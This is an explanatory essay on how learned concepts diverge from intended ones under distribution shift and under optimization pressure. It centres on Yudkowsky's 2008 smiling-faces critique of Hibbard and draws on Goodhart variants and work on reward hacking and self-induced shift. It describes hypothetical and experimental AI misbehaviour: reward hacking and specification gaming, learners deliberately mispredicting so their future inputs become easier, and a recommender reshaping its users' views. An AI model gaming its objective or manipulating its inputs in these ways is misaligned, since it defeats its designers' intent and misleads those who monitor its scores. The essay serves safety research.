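# Distribution shift and optimization pressure: two ways a learned concept can come apart from the intended one

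## The smiling-faces argument of 2008 and the two ways a concept can fail

A computer program can learn a concept, such as "smile" or "tank", from labeled examples. The learned concept is how the program sorts inputs after training. It may differ from the intended concept, which is how the people who supplied the labels meant inputs to be sorted. Distribution shift and optimization pressure can both reveal such differences. Under distribution shift, the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the program's answers, such as a change of season or a customer using a different camera. Under optimization pressure, a person or process selects inputs because the learned concept scores them highly or gets them wrong.

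The distinction bears on a well-known argument in AI safety. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that a very capable machine built to value human smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He was criticizing a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and both the proposal and the criticism depend on how machines learn from labeled examples.

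### Learning from labeled examples

Suppose someone wants a program that picks out smiling faces. She collects 200 photographs, labels each one "smile" or "no smile", and sets half of them aside. The program is a formula that takes in a photo's pixels and outputs an answer, and it contains many adjustable numbers called weights. (A neural network is a formula of this kind, built from layers of simple units.) A training procedure runs the other 100 photos through the formula and adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels. This is called supervised learning, and the fitted formula is called a classifier.

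A perfect match on the training photos proves little because, as Yudkowsky points out in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, the network could have memorized a hundred special cases. If the classifier also labels all hundred photos in the drawer correctly, memorization cannot explain the result. A classifier with a 3 percent error rate on such photos would label all hundred correctly less than 5 percent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so the owner of one that passes can be fairly confident that its error rate on such photos is below 3 percent.

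The calculation applies only to "such photos", meaning photos that come, independently of one another, from the same process that produced the ones in the drawer, with the same sorts of people, cameras and lighting in the same proportions. That process is the training distribution, and a full description of it would give the probability of every possible input. If later photos come from a different process, the classifier may still do well on them, but the test on the photos in the drawer gives no reason to expect it.

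Yudkowsky shows by a count how many concepts can fit the same labels. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept here is any way of dividing those images into "yes" and "no", and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways of doing that. Each labeled photo eliminates the half of the remaining concepts that give it the opposite label. After a hundred photos, 2^(2^65,536 − 100) concepts still fit every label, and the exponent has barely changed. The learning procedure selects one of them through its inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to favor some concepts over others. With a good bias, the learned concept will usually match people's judgments on photos much like the training photos, but the labels don't ensure that it will match them on other images.

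An optimizer is a procedure that searches a set of options for the one that scores best on some measure. A route planner, for example, searches for the route with the shortest travel time. Training a classifier uses an optimizer to search over settings of the weights. The smiling-faces argument involves a second optimizer, which runs after training and searches over actions, using the classifier's output as the score.

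### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard set out that arrangement in 2001 in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the periodical *Computer Graphics*. He guessed that people would build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and asked what would keep them safe. He had no faith in fixed rules of conduct like Isaac Asimov's three laws for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he disliked the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He reasoned that any machine that learns needs values that reinforce some behaviors and discourage others, and that the safe choice was to make human happiness the value.

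In the first stage of the plan, engineers would build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. In the second, they would "hard-wire the result of this learning" into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behavior and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard added that the machines could also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict securities prices, and take the predictions as values too. The classifier from the first stage thus becomes the score for the optimizer in the second.

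Hibbard did warn that if designers reduced the values to a single number, such as average happiness, a machine might be rewarded for behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. This concern is about how to combine the happiness of many people. It assumes that the recognizer can identify happiness correctly, and the recognizer was what Yudkowsky criticized.

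### Yudkowsky's reply, 2006 to 2008

Most of the argument existed in 2006, though it is usually dated to 2008. On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky sent an email titled *Two draft papers* to several mailing lists, asking readers to look for gross mistakes in two chapters he had written for a forthcoming book. One of the chapters used Hibbard's plan as an example of failure. Hibbard objected in an email of 5 June 2006. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June 2006, explaining that he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted him to quote particular people and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. Hibbard's email of 15 June 2006 records another exchange between them. Hibbard also published a short web page, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). In his draft of 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky thanked Hibbard and others for their comments.

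*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* appeared in 2008 as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic and published by Oxford University Press. *Magical Categories* followed as an online essay on 24 August 2008, and a version of the chapter material appeared again in a 2012 Springer collection.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky calls Hibbard's plan a technical failure, meaning code that runs exactly as written but does something its programmer didn't expect. He imagines engineers training a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. He asks whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person, and whether a superintelligent machine with that network wired in as its values would end up covering the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. He answers that it might.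 Hibbard thought the scenario contradicted itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

The essay illustrates the first half of the argument with a toy example, an earlier version of which appears in the June 2006 emails. The training data consist of three smiles, labeled positive, and eight other items, labeled negative: some frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. After developing further, the machine encounters eleven new items. One is a smile, two are molecular smiley faces, and the rest include galaxies and nanofactories (factories that assemble objects molecule by molecule). One concept that fits the training labels includes only the new smile, while another that fits equally well also includes the molecular smiley faces. People prefer the first concept, but Yudkowsky argues that this preference is a fact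 about people and that nothing in the training data reflects it in a way that would distinguish the two concepts. Which one the machine learns therefore depends on its inductive bias.

### The tank classifier

To show that machines do learn the wrong concept, Yudkowsky told a story that had long circulated among computer scientists. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged enemy tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It learned to label those photos correctly, and then labeled the remaining hundred correctly too. The researchers gave the network to the Pentagon, whose own tests found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

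The researchers in the story applied the drawer test properly, holding back half their photos, and the network got a perfect score on them. But the held-back photos came from the same two batches as the training photos, so the photos with tanks were the cloudy ones in both sets. A network that detected cloudy weather would have gotten the same score as one that detected tanks.

Yudkowsky warned that the story "might or might not be fact" and that he had never traced a source for it. A footnote in the 2012 version, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the caution but adds that such failures are a major practical concern for anyone who builds neural networks. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on that version, recalled hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and did not think it taught much.

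The tank failure probably never happened. The web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992, and they disagree on nearly every important detail. In the earliest, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks were photographed in sun and the empty woods under cloud. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film developed differently. In another version, the network relied on the angle of the shadows, because the tanks had left by the afternoon. The legend does have a real project in its background. In the early 1960s, engineers at the Philco-Ford company built a system to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. But the surviving accounts record no failure, and the engineers had planned a processing step that removed overall brightness from the images. According to the essay, the legend most likely began with a speculative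 question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

For these reasons, the story is not evidence of how often such failures occur or how bad they are. It still works as an illustration, which is all Yudkowsky claimed for it when Hibbard complained in 2006.

### The two failures side by side

The tank network classifies whatever photos people give it. Weather and tanks were correlated differently in the Pentagon's photos than in the researchers', but nobody had chosen the photos based on how the network would classify them. The damage is also limited because the network's owners can notice the failure. If sunny and cloudy photos are equally common with and without tanks, a weather detector is right about half the time, no better than chance, as in the story, and its owners send it back.

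The rarity of a smile detector's mistakes is reassuring when it is used to sort photos, but not when a machine builds whatever the detector scores highest. Suppose the detector agrees with people about nearly everything anyone has ever photographed. The machine can also score designs unlike anything in those photographs, and it makes the highest-scoring design in bulk. Suppose that exactly one of ten million designs outscores every real smile and involves no happy person. A test on a thousand designs drawn at random has one chance in ten thousand of including that design, but a machine that scores all ten million will pick it every time.

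*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* separates the problems in much the same way. It argues that biased training data is a real problem but that the tank story exaggerates it, and that people worried about AI would do better to think about systems that optimize for the wrong goal.

Yudkowsky's scenario, however, involves both kinds of failure. The machine's detector scores a molecular smiley face highly, but no training photo showed one, and the machine's own search creates these new inputs. Yudkowsky made the connection himself in June 2006, arguing that a young AI cannot cover the galaxy in smileys, so nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile", and that by the time the AI can do it, correction comes too late.

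The argument can be read in two ways. The failure may come from the change of context, as it did with the tanks, in which case the machine's power only makes an ordinary mistake much more harmful. Or it may come from the search for high-scoring inputs, which would cause failures even in a detector that had passed its tests in every kind of weather. The argument could depend on either failure, but the tank story Yudkowsky chose to illustrate it includes only a change of weather and no such search. The story also can't count as a test of either failure, so the evidence has to come from experiments on real classifiers and agents.

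## How inputs that are merely new differ from inputs that are searched for

To sort experiments by the failure they tested, we need a rule for telling the two failures apart. The weather in the tank story and the search for high-scoring designs in the smiley-face scenario are easy to classify. Many real systems are harder to classify because their outputs influence which inputs they receive next.

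### A test based on dependence

Let f be the learned concept, h the intended concept, and D the set of inputs on which they disagree. An input is a complete case, including facts the program cannot observe, so a house full of unread books and a house full of often-read ones are different inputs even if the program only counts books. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of inputs that arrive after training. The error rate on the training distribution is P(D), the probability that an input drawn from P falls in D, and the test on the photos in the drawer estimates it. The error rate in later use is Q(D).

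Under plain distribution shift, Q does not depend on f. Suppose a theater runs a smile detector on photos of actors lit from below, and the detector mistakes the shadows on their faces for smiles, so Q(D) is high. If training had instead produced a detector that works on faces lit from below but fails on faces in profile, the theater would still have taken the same photos. Q would be the same, and the error rate would differ only because D would be different.

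Under optimization pressure, the input distribution Q depends on the learned detector f. Someone who searches a large collection for the photos with the highest smile scores will turn up the kinds of photo that the detector wrongly gives high scores, whether those are faces lit from below or faces in profile.

This suggests a working test, which is to ask whether the later inputs would change if the learned concept were replaced with a different one that fits the training data equally well and everything else stayed the same. If they would not, this is plain distribution shift. If they would, the cause may still not be optimization pressure, because a system can change its own inputs without anyone searching for high scores or mistakes. Under optimization pressure, the inputs would follow the new concept's high scores or its mistakes.

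### Best-of-n selection

The easiest kind of optimization pressure to calculate with is best-of-n selection, which means drawing n candidates independently from a source, scoring each with the learned concept, and keeping the highest-scoring one. Engineers often use it to improve language models' answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that researchers have also used it to get models to break their safety rules (jailbreaking).

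Suppose D has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P and its members outscore everything else. Best-of-n then picks a member of D whenever at least one of the n candidates belongs to D. Each candidate falls outside D with probability 0.9999, so all n do with probability 0.9999^n, and the chance of picking a member of D is 1 − 0.9999^n. The next subsection explains the limits in the last two columns of the table.

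| Candidates (n) | Chance of picking a member of D | n × P(D) | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | above 100% | 10.5 |

The source of candidates never changes. Before selection, one candidate in ten thousand belongs to D, as in training, so anyone who inspected the candidates at that stage would conclude that no shift had occurred. The shift appears only among the candidates that the selection keeps.

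If 30 percent of the theater's photos fall in D, its error rate is about thirty times that of best-of-100, even though nobody searches for anything. It is also less than half that of best-of-10,000. We therefore can't tell from an error rate which failure produced it, but we can tell by swapping the learned concept. Suppose both users switch to a new detector whose mistakes are just as rare under P and score just as high, but involve profiles instead of footlights. Best-of-10,000 still picks a mistake 63 percent of the time, because the search now finds profiles. The theater's error rate falls to the share of its photos that show profiles, which may be close to zero.

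The result in the example depends heavily on the assumption that the mistakes score highest. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution that best-of-n produces when no two candidates tie. Let a be the share of the source that scores at or below a given candidate, and b the share that scores strictly below it. The probability of picking that candidate is a^n − b^n. For the set D in the example, a is 1 and b is 0.9999, which gives the formula above. If the members of D scored lowest instead, a would be 0.0001 and b would be 0, and best-of-100 would practically never pick one.

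Selection can make even fairly high-scoring candidates less likely to appear. When individual candidates are rare, the formula implies that selection multiplies the probability of a candidate at rank u (where u is the share of candidates scoring below it) by about n × u^(n−1). With n = 100, a candidate at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, while one at the 95th percentile becomes only about 0.6 times as likely, and one at the median almost never appears. A detector that wrongly gives middling scores to unhappy faces will therefore make fewer of those mistakes under selection than in testing.

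### Limits on the damage

Best-of-n can raise the probability of any input at most n-fold. The procedure must draw an input before it can pick it, and the chance of drawing a given input at least once in n draws is at most n times the chance for a single draw. The same reasoning applies to the whole set D, so the error rate is at most n × P(D). The error rate is close to this limit when the mistakes score highest and n is small compared with 1/P(D). At n = 10,000 the limit reaches 100 percent, so it no longer restricts the error rate.

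The test on the photos in the drawer still has some value under selection, provided the selection is mild. If a detector errs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs from P, picking the highest-scoring of 100 such inputs gives an error rate below 1 percent, no matter which inputs it gets wrong or how highly it scores them. If the candidates come from a source other than P, the limit depends on the error rate on that source, which the test did not measure.

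Researchers often measure how far a selection has moved the inputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each input x, take the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which the new distribution changes its probability. Then average these logarithms over inputs drawn from Q. The result is zero if Q and P are identical and positive otherwise. (The logarithms here are natural ones.)

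The usual formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes from treating the ranks as a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Selection multiplies the probability of rank u by n × u^(n−1), and the logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper limit on the divergence, though many papers present it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n picks the lower-scoring output with probability 1/2^n, so for large n it nearly always returns the higher-scoring one. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so rare that n draws will almost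 certainly contain no repeats. Long answers from a language model may meet that condition, but one-word answers usually don't.

KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Suppose the theater's photos differ from the training photos only in that D makes up 30 percent of them instead of 0.01 percent, with the proportions inside and outside D unchanged. The divergence is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.0001) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9999), or about 2.2. Best-of-22 selection produces almost the same divergence but picks a member of D only 0.2 percent of the time. A shift with a small divergence can therefore cause a high error rate if it moves enough of the inputs into D.

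Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behavior to earn more reward, applies pressure differently from best-of-n. A common version maximizes the score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model. As Beirami and colleagues note, the exact solution multiplies the probability of each output by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Best-of-n depends only on how candidates rank, but here the size of the score differences also matters. Suppose every output outside D gets the same score and members of D score ten points more. With β = 2, D rises from 0.01 percent of outputs to about 1.5 percent. With β = 1, it rises to 69 percent. The increase isn't limited to a factor of n, as it is with best-of-n, so a learned concept that overrates a few rare outputs by a wide margin can do a lot of damage when the penalty is weak.

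### Small errors everywhere and small errors on average

The learned concept is often a score that people use as a proxy for something they value. Let M(x) be the proxy score of x and G(x) its true value. If M and G differ by at most ε on every available input, maximizing M loses at most 2ε of true value, however much search is done. To prove this, let x be the input with the highest proxy score and y the input with the highest true value. Then G(x) ≥ M(x) − ε ≥ M(y) − ε ≥ G(y) − 2ε. The first and third inequalities hold because M and G differ by at most ε, and the second holds because x has the highest proxy score.

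A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose the proxy is exactly right outside D, where true values range from 0 to 0.99, but equals 1 everywhere inside D, where the true value is 0. Since D has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average error is only 0.0001. Yet an unlimited search picks a member of D and gets a true value of 0 instead of 0.99.

For best-of-n, the average error limits the average loss, but this limit grows in proportion to n. If the proxy and the true value rank the same candidate highest, nothing is lost. If they rank different candidates highest, the loss is at most the sum of the proxy's errors on those two, by the reasoning used for 2ε. That sum can't exceed the total error over all n candidates, which is on average n times the average error. In the example, choosing the best of 100 loses at most 0.01 on average, but for 10,000 candidates the limit is 1, more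 than the whole range of true values outside D.

Machine learning tests nearly always report averages. The average is what matters when inputs come from P, and if n is known, it also gives some protection against a light search. A guarantee that holds under a heavy search requires accuracy on every available input, including those nobody has tested.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Economists encountered the problem of optimizing a proxy before machine learning researchers did. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". This is now called Goodhart's law, and people apply it to almost any measure that stops being reliable after it becomes a target.

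*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In the paper's setup, a regulator (anyone who tries to steer a system) cares about a quantity G but can observe only another quantity M, and keeps the states in which M exceeds some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. Let M = G + noise, with G and the noise both normally distributed around zero and equally variable. A candidate with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because on average half of a high score comes from noise. This can happen even when every candidate comes from P and none is unusual in kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with, since Bayes' rule can correct the overestimate. Choosing the highest score is still the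 best policy here, and it still improves G. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, M = G + error, with different kinds of error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect, but other kinds can make the variant severe. If very large errors are more common than very large true values (technically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores, and the very highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors. Searching harder then makes the results worse, even without a new kind of input or an opponent.

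In extremal Goodhart, selection carries the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. One cause is a model too simple for the full range. Suppose the true benefit G of x units of some treatment is x − x²/100, and people have only tried amounts up to 5. The straight line M = x fits their observations to within 0.25. Maximizing M over amounts up to 100 leads to 100, where the benefit is zero, rather than 50, where the benefit peaks at 25. Another cause is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speeds engineers designed them for.

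Extremal Goodhart combines the two failures. The error occurs under unfamiliar conditions, and Manheim and Garrabrant liken it to "out of sample prediction", the usual setting for distribution shift. Such errors can also occur without selection. A storm can push a wind gauge past its limits, and the straight line would be just as wrong if people started taking 100 units for some unrelated reason. A case is extremal Goodhart only if selection on the proxy brought the system into those conditions, as it did with the microscopic smiley faces.

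Causal Goodhart requires acting on the world, whereas selecting among existing candidates is enough for the regressional and extremal variants. For example, a teacher who changes a student's grade raises the measure without the student learning more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper that measured how true quality falls as the search for high learned scores intensifies, gives an example from language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score outputs, may then learn to reward length. Selecting answers by their reward model scores then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

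Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart can occur even when the regulator understands the original relationship perfectly. A map of wind speeds can be accurate until someone builds enough windmills to slow the wind. Checking the map against new measurements before the windmills were built would have found no errors.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. The agent may exploit a measure it knows the regulator will use, or respond to an incentive the regulator created. In the standard example, the authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this story as possibly untrue. This category is less distinct than the rest because the agent can work through any of the other mechanisms, for instance by finding extreme cases or manipulating the measure. Manheim conceded in a later discussion,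 *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, that the category was less clear and needed further work.

All four variants of Goodhart's law count as optimization pressure under the dependence test, because a different proxy would lead people to select different candidates, build in different places or breed something other than cobras. Goodhart's law does not cover a change in the weather, because it would happen whatever anyone measured.

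### Shifts that a system brings about itself

A system's outputs can change its later inputs even when no one is searching for high scores. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) called this auto-induced distributional shift, or self-induced shift for short. They contrast it with the case of a program that predicts car crashes and was trained on summer data. The program's inputs shift when the roads are snowy, but the program didn't cause the snow.

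Krueger and colleagues stress that self-induced shift can be harmless or even desirable. A program that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data by preventing some of the crashes it predicts. Its inputs depend on its outputs, so this isn't plain distribution shift. But nobody chose the new inputs because the program scored them highly or got them wrong, and nothing drives the program toward its own mistakes.

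Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news recommender that its designers grade on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict. They distinguish two ways users might become easier to predict. The mix of users may change, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs. Or the same users may come to want different things, which is concept shift, a change in the correct answer for a given input.

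In this example, the recommender's error rate Q(D) can fall because people have changed to fit its predictions. Someone who monitored only accuracy would consider this a success, even though the designers never wanted the system to reshape its audience.

Whether a learner exploits such an opportunity depends on how it is trained. In one experiment, Krueger and colleagues had a learner predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. However, if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict. The learner could therefore reduce its later error by making a worse prediction now. An ordinary learner, which adjusted itself to reduce its current error, predicted close to zero as intended.

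Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best-performing 20 percent. The task and the measure of success stayed the same, but the learners now sometimes made the wrong prediction to get the later benefit. Population-based training graded learners after several steps, when the benefit had already arrived, so it favored those that had made their own inputs easier. Learners could shift their own inputs with or without this procedure, but there was optimization pressure to do so only when selection happened late enough to reflect the results. In the recommender simulation, users' interests also drifted earlier, faster and further under population-based training. The simulation was built so that drift would occur, so these results concern what amplifies drift and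 can't be used to estimate how common it is in practice.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general framework for such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the notation used here, Q becomes a function of f, meaning that each classifier produces its own distribution of cases. A review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) counts both self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as performative, and the collision warning is self-negating. The framework is broader than optimization pressure because it covers any dependence of Q on f, whatever its direction.

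### People who change to suit a classifier

Often the people whom a classifier judges do the searching. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books at home to decide whom to admit, parents who learned of this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

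Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant starts with input x, may change it to another input y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. Contestant therefore makes the lowest-cost change that achieves acceptance if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise keeps x. Jury wants the decision to be correct for the original x.

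Suppose that each book costs 0.04, so that parents will buy up to nearly 50 books to get a child admitted, and that the school wants families who already own more than 100. If it announces a cutoff of 100, every family with more than 50 books gets in. If it announces 150, only families who started with more than 100 can get in, as the school intended. When the search has a known cost, the designer can predict where it will end and allow for it. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to do this for a broad class of costs. On data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method did better than a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and with errors in the assumed costs.

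After the correction, a family in the example that honestly owned 120 books must buy 30 more to be admitted. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, showed that stricter cutoffs like this one help the institution but burden the people it judges.

Strategic classification clearly counts as optimization pressure under the dependence test, because families buy a different number of books if the cutoff moves and none if books are dropped from the formula. The purchase price limits this search much as n limits best-of-n. More recent work keeps the same basic game. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), for example, uses it with an adjustable weight on the cost of changing.

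Searchers can have different goals. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) contrasts earlier models, in which opponents want to mislead the classifier and don't care which label they get, with the model of Hardt and colleagues, in which people want a particular label, such as acceptance. Opponents in the earlier models look for D directly, while applicants who want to be accepted reach D only if the easiest way to get accepted runs through it.

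Sometimes the easiest way to get a high score avoids D altogether. Parents might respond to the school's rule by reading with their children, who then do better at school. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use a causal framework to distinguish gaming from this kind of improvement. Pressure toward a high score does harm only to the extent that exploiting the classifier's mistakes is easier than developing the quality it was meant to detect.

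### Separate items on the lists of safety problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed "avoiding reward hacking" and "robustness to distributional shift" as separate problems among its five, which it sorted by where in the design process things go wrong. It placed reward hacking under mistakes in the objective, which would cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. It placed distributional shift among cases where the objective is right but the system learned from too little data or badly chosen data. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot hacks its reward if it closes its eyes so that it sees no mess, and it suffers from distributional shift if habits it learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor.

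A learned objective doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it can be wrong for lack of data and a system that optimizes it can then exploit the error. Amodei and colleagues discuss this case under reward hacking, warning that a learned reward over many dimensions may be exploitable if it has extremely high values along even one of them. They also give an example of Goodhart's law in which a cleaning robot's success normally correlates with how much bleach it uses, but if its reward depends on bleach use, it may pour bleach down the drain.

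In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test environments for a similar list of problems, which they divided into specification and robustness. They put reward gaming under specification, and distributional shift and adversaries under robustness. The dependence test instead groups adversaries with reward gaming, since both depend on what the system has learned.

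Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explained in *Specification gaming* that when an objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer algorithm would miss. The best-of-n table shows the same effect, since the learned concept and its errors are identical in every row and only the strength of the search changes. Krakovna and colleagues also mention poor generalization as one reason why a learned reward might be wrong.

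### Whether optimization is only one more kind of shift

One could object that the distinction is unnecessary, because once a search has finished, the selected inputs have some distribution Q, and the error rate is Q(D), just as it is for the theater. Some researchers already describe such cases as distribution shift. Milli and colleagues call people's responses to a classifier "strategic covariate shift", and Perdomo and colleagues observe that when designers ignore the influence of predictions, that influence shows up as distribution shift, which designers routinely handle by retraining.

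The objection is correct about the formula. Someone who labels a fair sample of the selected inputs gets a valid estimate of the current error rate, however those inputs were selected. Problems arise when she uses those labels to repair the classifier.

Suppose the theater labels its footlit photos and retrains its detector until it handles them. The theater keeps sending the same sort of photo, so the error rate falls from 30 percent to nearly zero and stays there. Now suppose a company selecting the best of 100,000 candidates labels the winners and retrains its detector, eliminating every mistake in D. If the new detector has other mistakes that score highest and are half as common, at 1 in 20,000, the selection finds one of these 99.3 percent of the time. Retraining has halved the error rate under P but barely changed the error rate after selection.

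To bring the company's error rate down to 1 percent, retraining would have to reduce the highest-scoring mistakes to about 1 in 10 million. Confirming this with the test on the photos in the drawer would require about 30 million correctly labeled examples in a row, at the confidence level used for the hundred photos. The theater needs only a few hundred labels to confirm a 1 percent error rate on its own photos.

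In some cases, the difference is one of degree. Perdomo and colleagues define an equilibrium for repeated retraining, where the classifier is already the best one for the distribution it produces. Under some conditions, retraining converges to such a point, where further retraining doesn't change the classifier. The school with the known book prices could calculate a good cutoff. When a search is weak, is easy to predict, or takes a lot of money or effort, treating it as one more shift may work well enough.

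Optimization is not always more dangerous than a plain shift. A plain shift can land entirely on D by bad luck, while the harm from a mild search over familiar candidates has a guaranteed limit. Under optimization pressure, unlike a plain shift, Q changes whenever f does, moving toward whatever the new f overrates.

A sample of later inputs cannot show by itself whether those inputs depend on the classifier, because the theater and a search could in principle produce the same Q. An experimenter can test for this dependence by training several classifiers on the same data from different random starting points, applying the same procedure to each, and checking whether the resulting inputs differ. In CoinRun, a video game used to test trained agents, researchers moved a coin from its usual place, and the coin would have been in the same new place for any agent. Best-of-n selection, by contrast,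 can keep different candidates from the same batch when it uses differently trained scores.

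## Which mechanism the 2008 argument relied on

Yudkowsky's argument relies on both mechanisms. Distribution shift explains why a learned concept of "smile" might cover objects nobody would call smiles, and optimization pressure explains why a powerful machine would fill the galaxy with them. Yudkowsky didn't separate the two, and most of his wording describes distribution shift.

Four premises from Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories*, the book chapter and his emails with Hibbard are enough to reconstruct his argument. These premises depend on different failures.

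### Four premises

The argument starts from the limits of testing. A detector's past success doesn't guarantee future success once its inputs stop coming from the same process, and Yudkowsky applies this even to "the slightest difference in context". Distribution shift and optimization pressure can both create such a difference. A change of weather alters the inputs, and a search picks out the highest-scoring ones, which aren't a fair sample of the training distribution. But a detector without a guarantee may still be right about every input it receives, so the argument also has to explain why the detector would be wrong.

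Part of the explanation is that very many concepts fit the same examples. In the earlier count, 2^(2^65,536 − 100) concepts remained after a hundred labeled photos. Yudkowsky points out that singling out one concept by labels alone would take 2^65,536 labels, a number with 19,729 digits. Every possible image would then be labeled, leaving none to generalize to. In practice, the learner's inductive bias determines which of the remaining concepts it learns.

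This second premise can be true without either failure occurring. It implies that the learned and intended concepts probably differ on some images, but the classifier may never encounter those images. The count also can't show that a learner's bias is bad. A concept picked at random from those that fit the labels would classify only about half of new photos correctly, even photos from the training distribution. A classifier that passes the test on the photos in the drawer therefore almost certainly has a bias toward concepts much like people's, at least for such photos.

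Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that this agreement won't extend to unfamiliar cases comes from human values. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Suppose someone trains an AI on pictures of living and dead people from Ancient Greece, and the AI must then decide whether switching off Schiavo's life support is murder. Nobody in Ancient Greece was on life support, so the people labeling the pictures never had to weigh the moral considerations her case raises. Because those considerations didn't influence the labels, the AI can't infer them from the labels. It could get her case right only if its bias already happened to agree with people's judgment.

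The Schiavo example involves distribution shift without optimization pressure, since doctors developed life support for reasons unrelated to any classifier. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that people consult their values when they extend a word to a new kind of case, and that whether the word applies can depend on what they want to use it for. He notes that someone asked to classify artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint. The same person would not want a powerful machine to count paint as a happy human.

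People disagreed bitterly about the Schiavo case, but hardly anyone would hesitate over a molecular smiley face. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that people aren't aware of their own moral reasoning, so they underestimate how complicated their concept is. He may be right, but the judgment would also be easy if the concept's boundary were simple.

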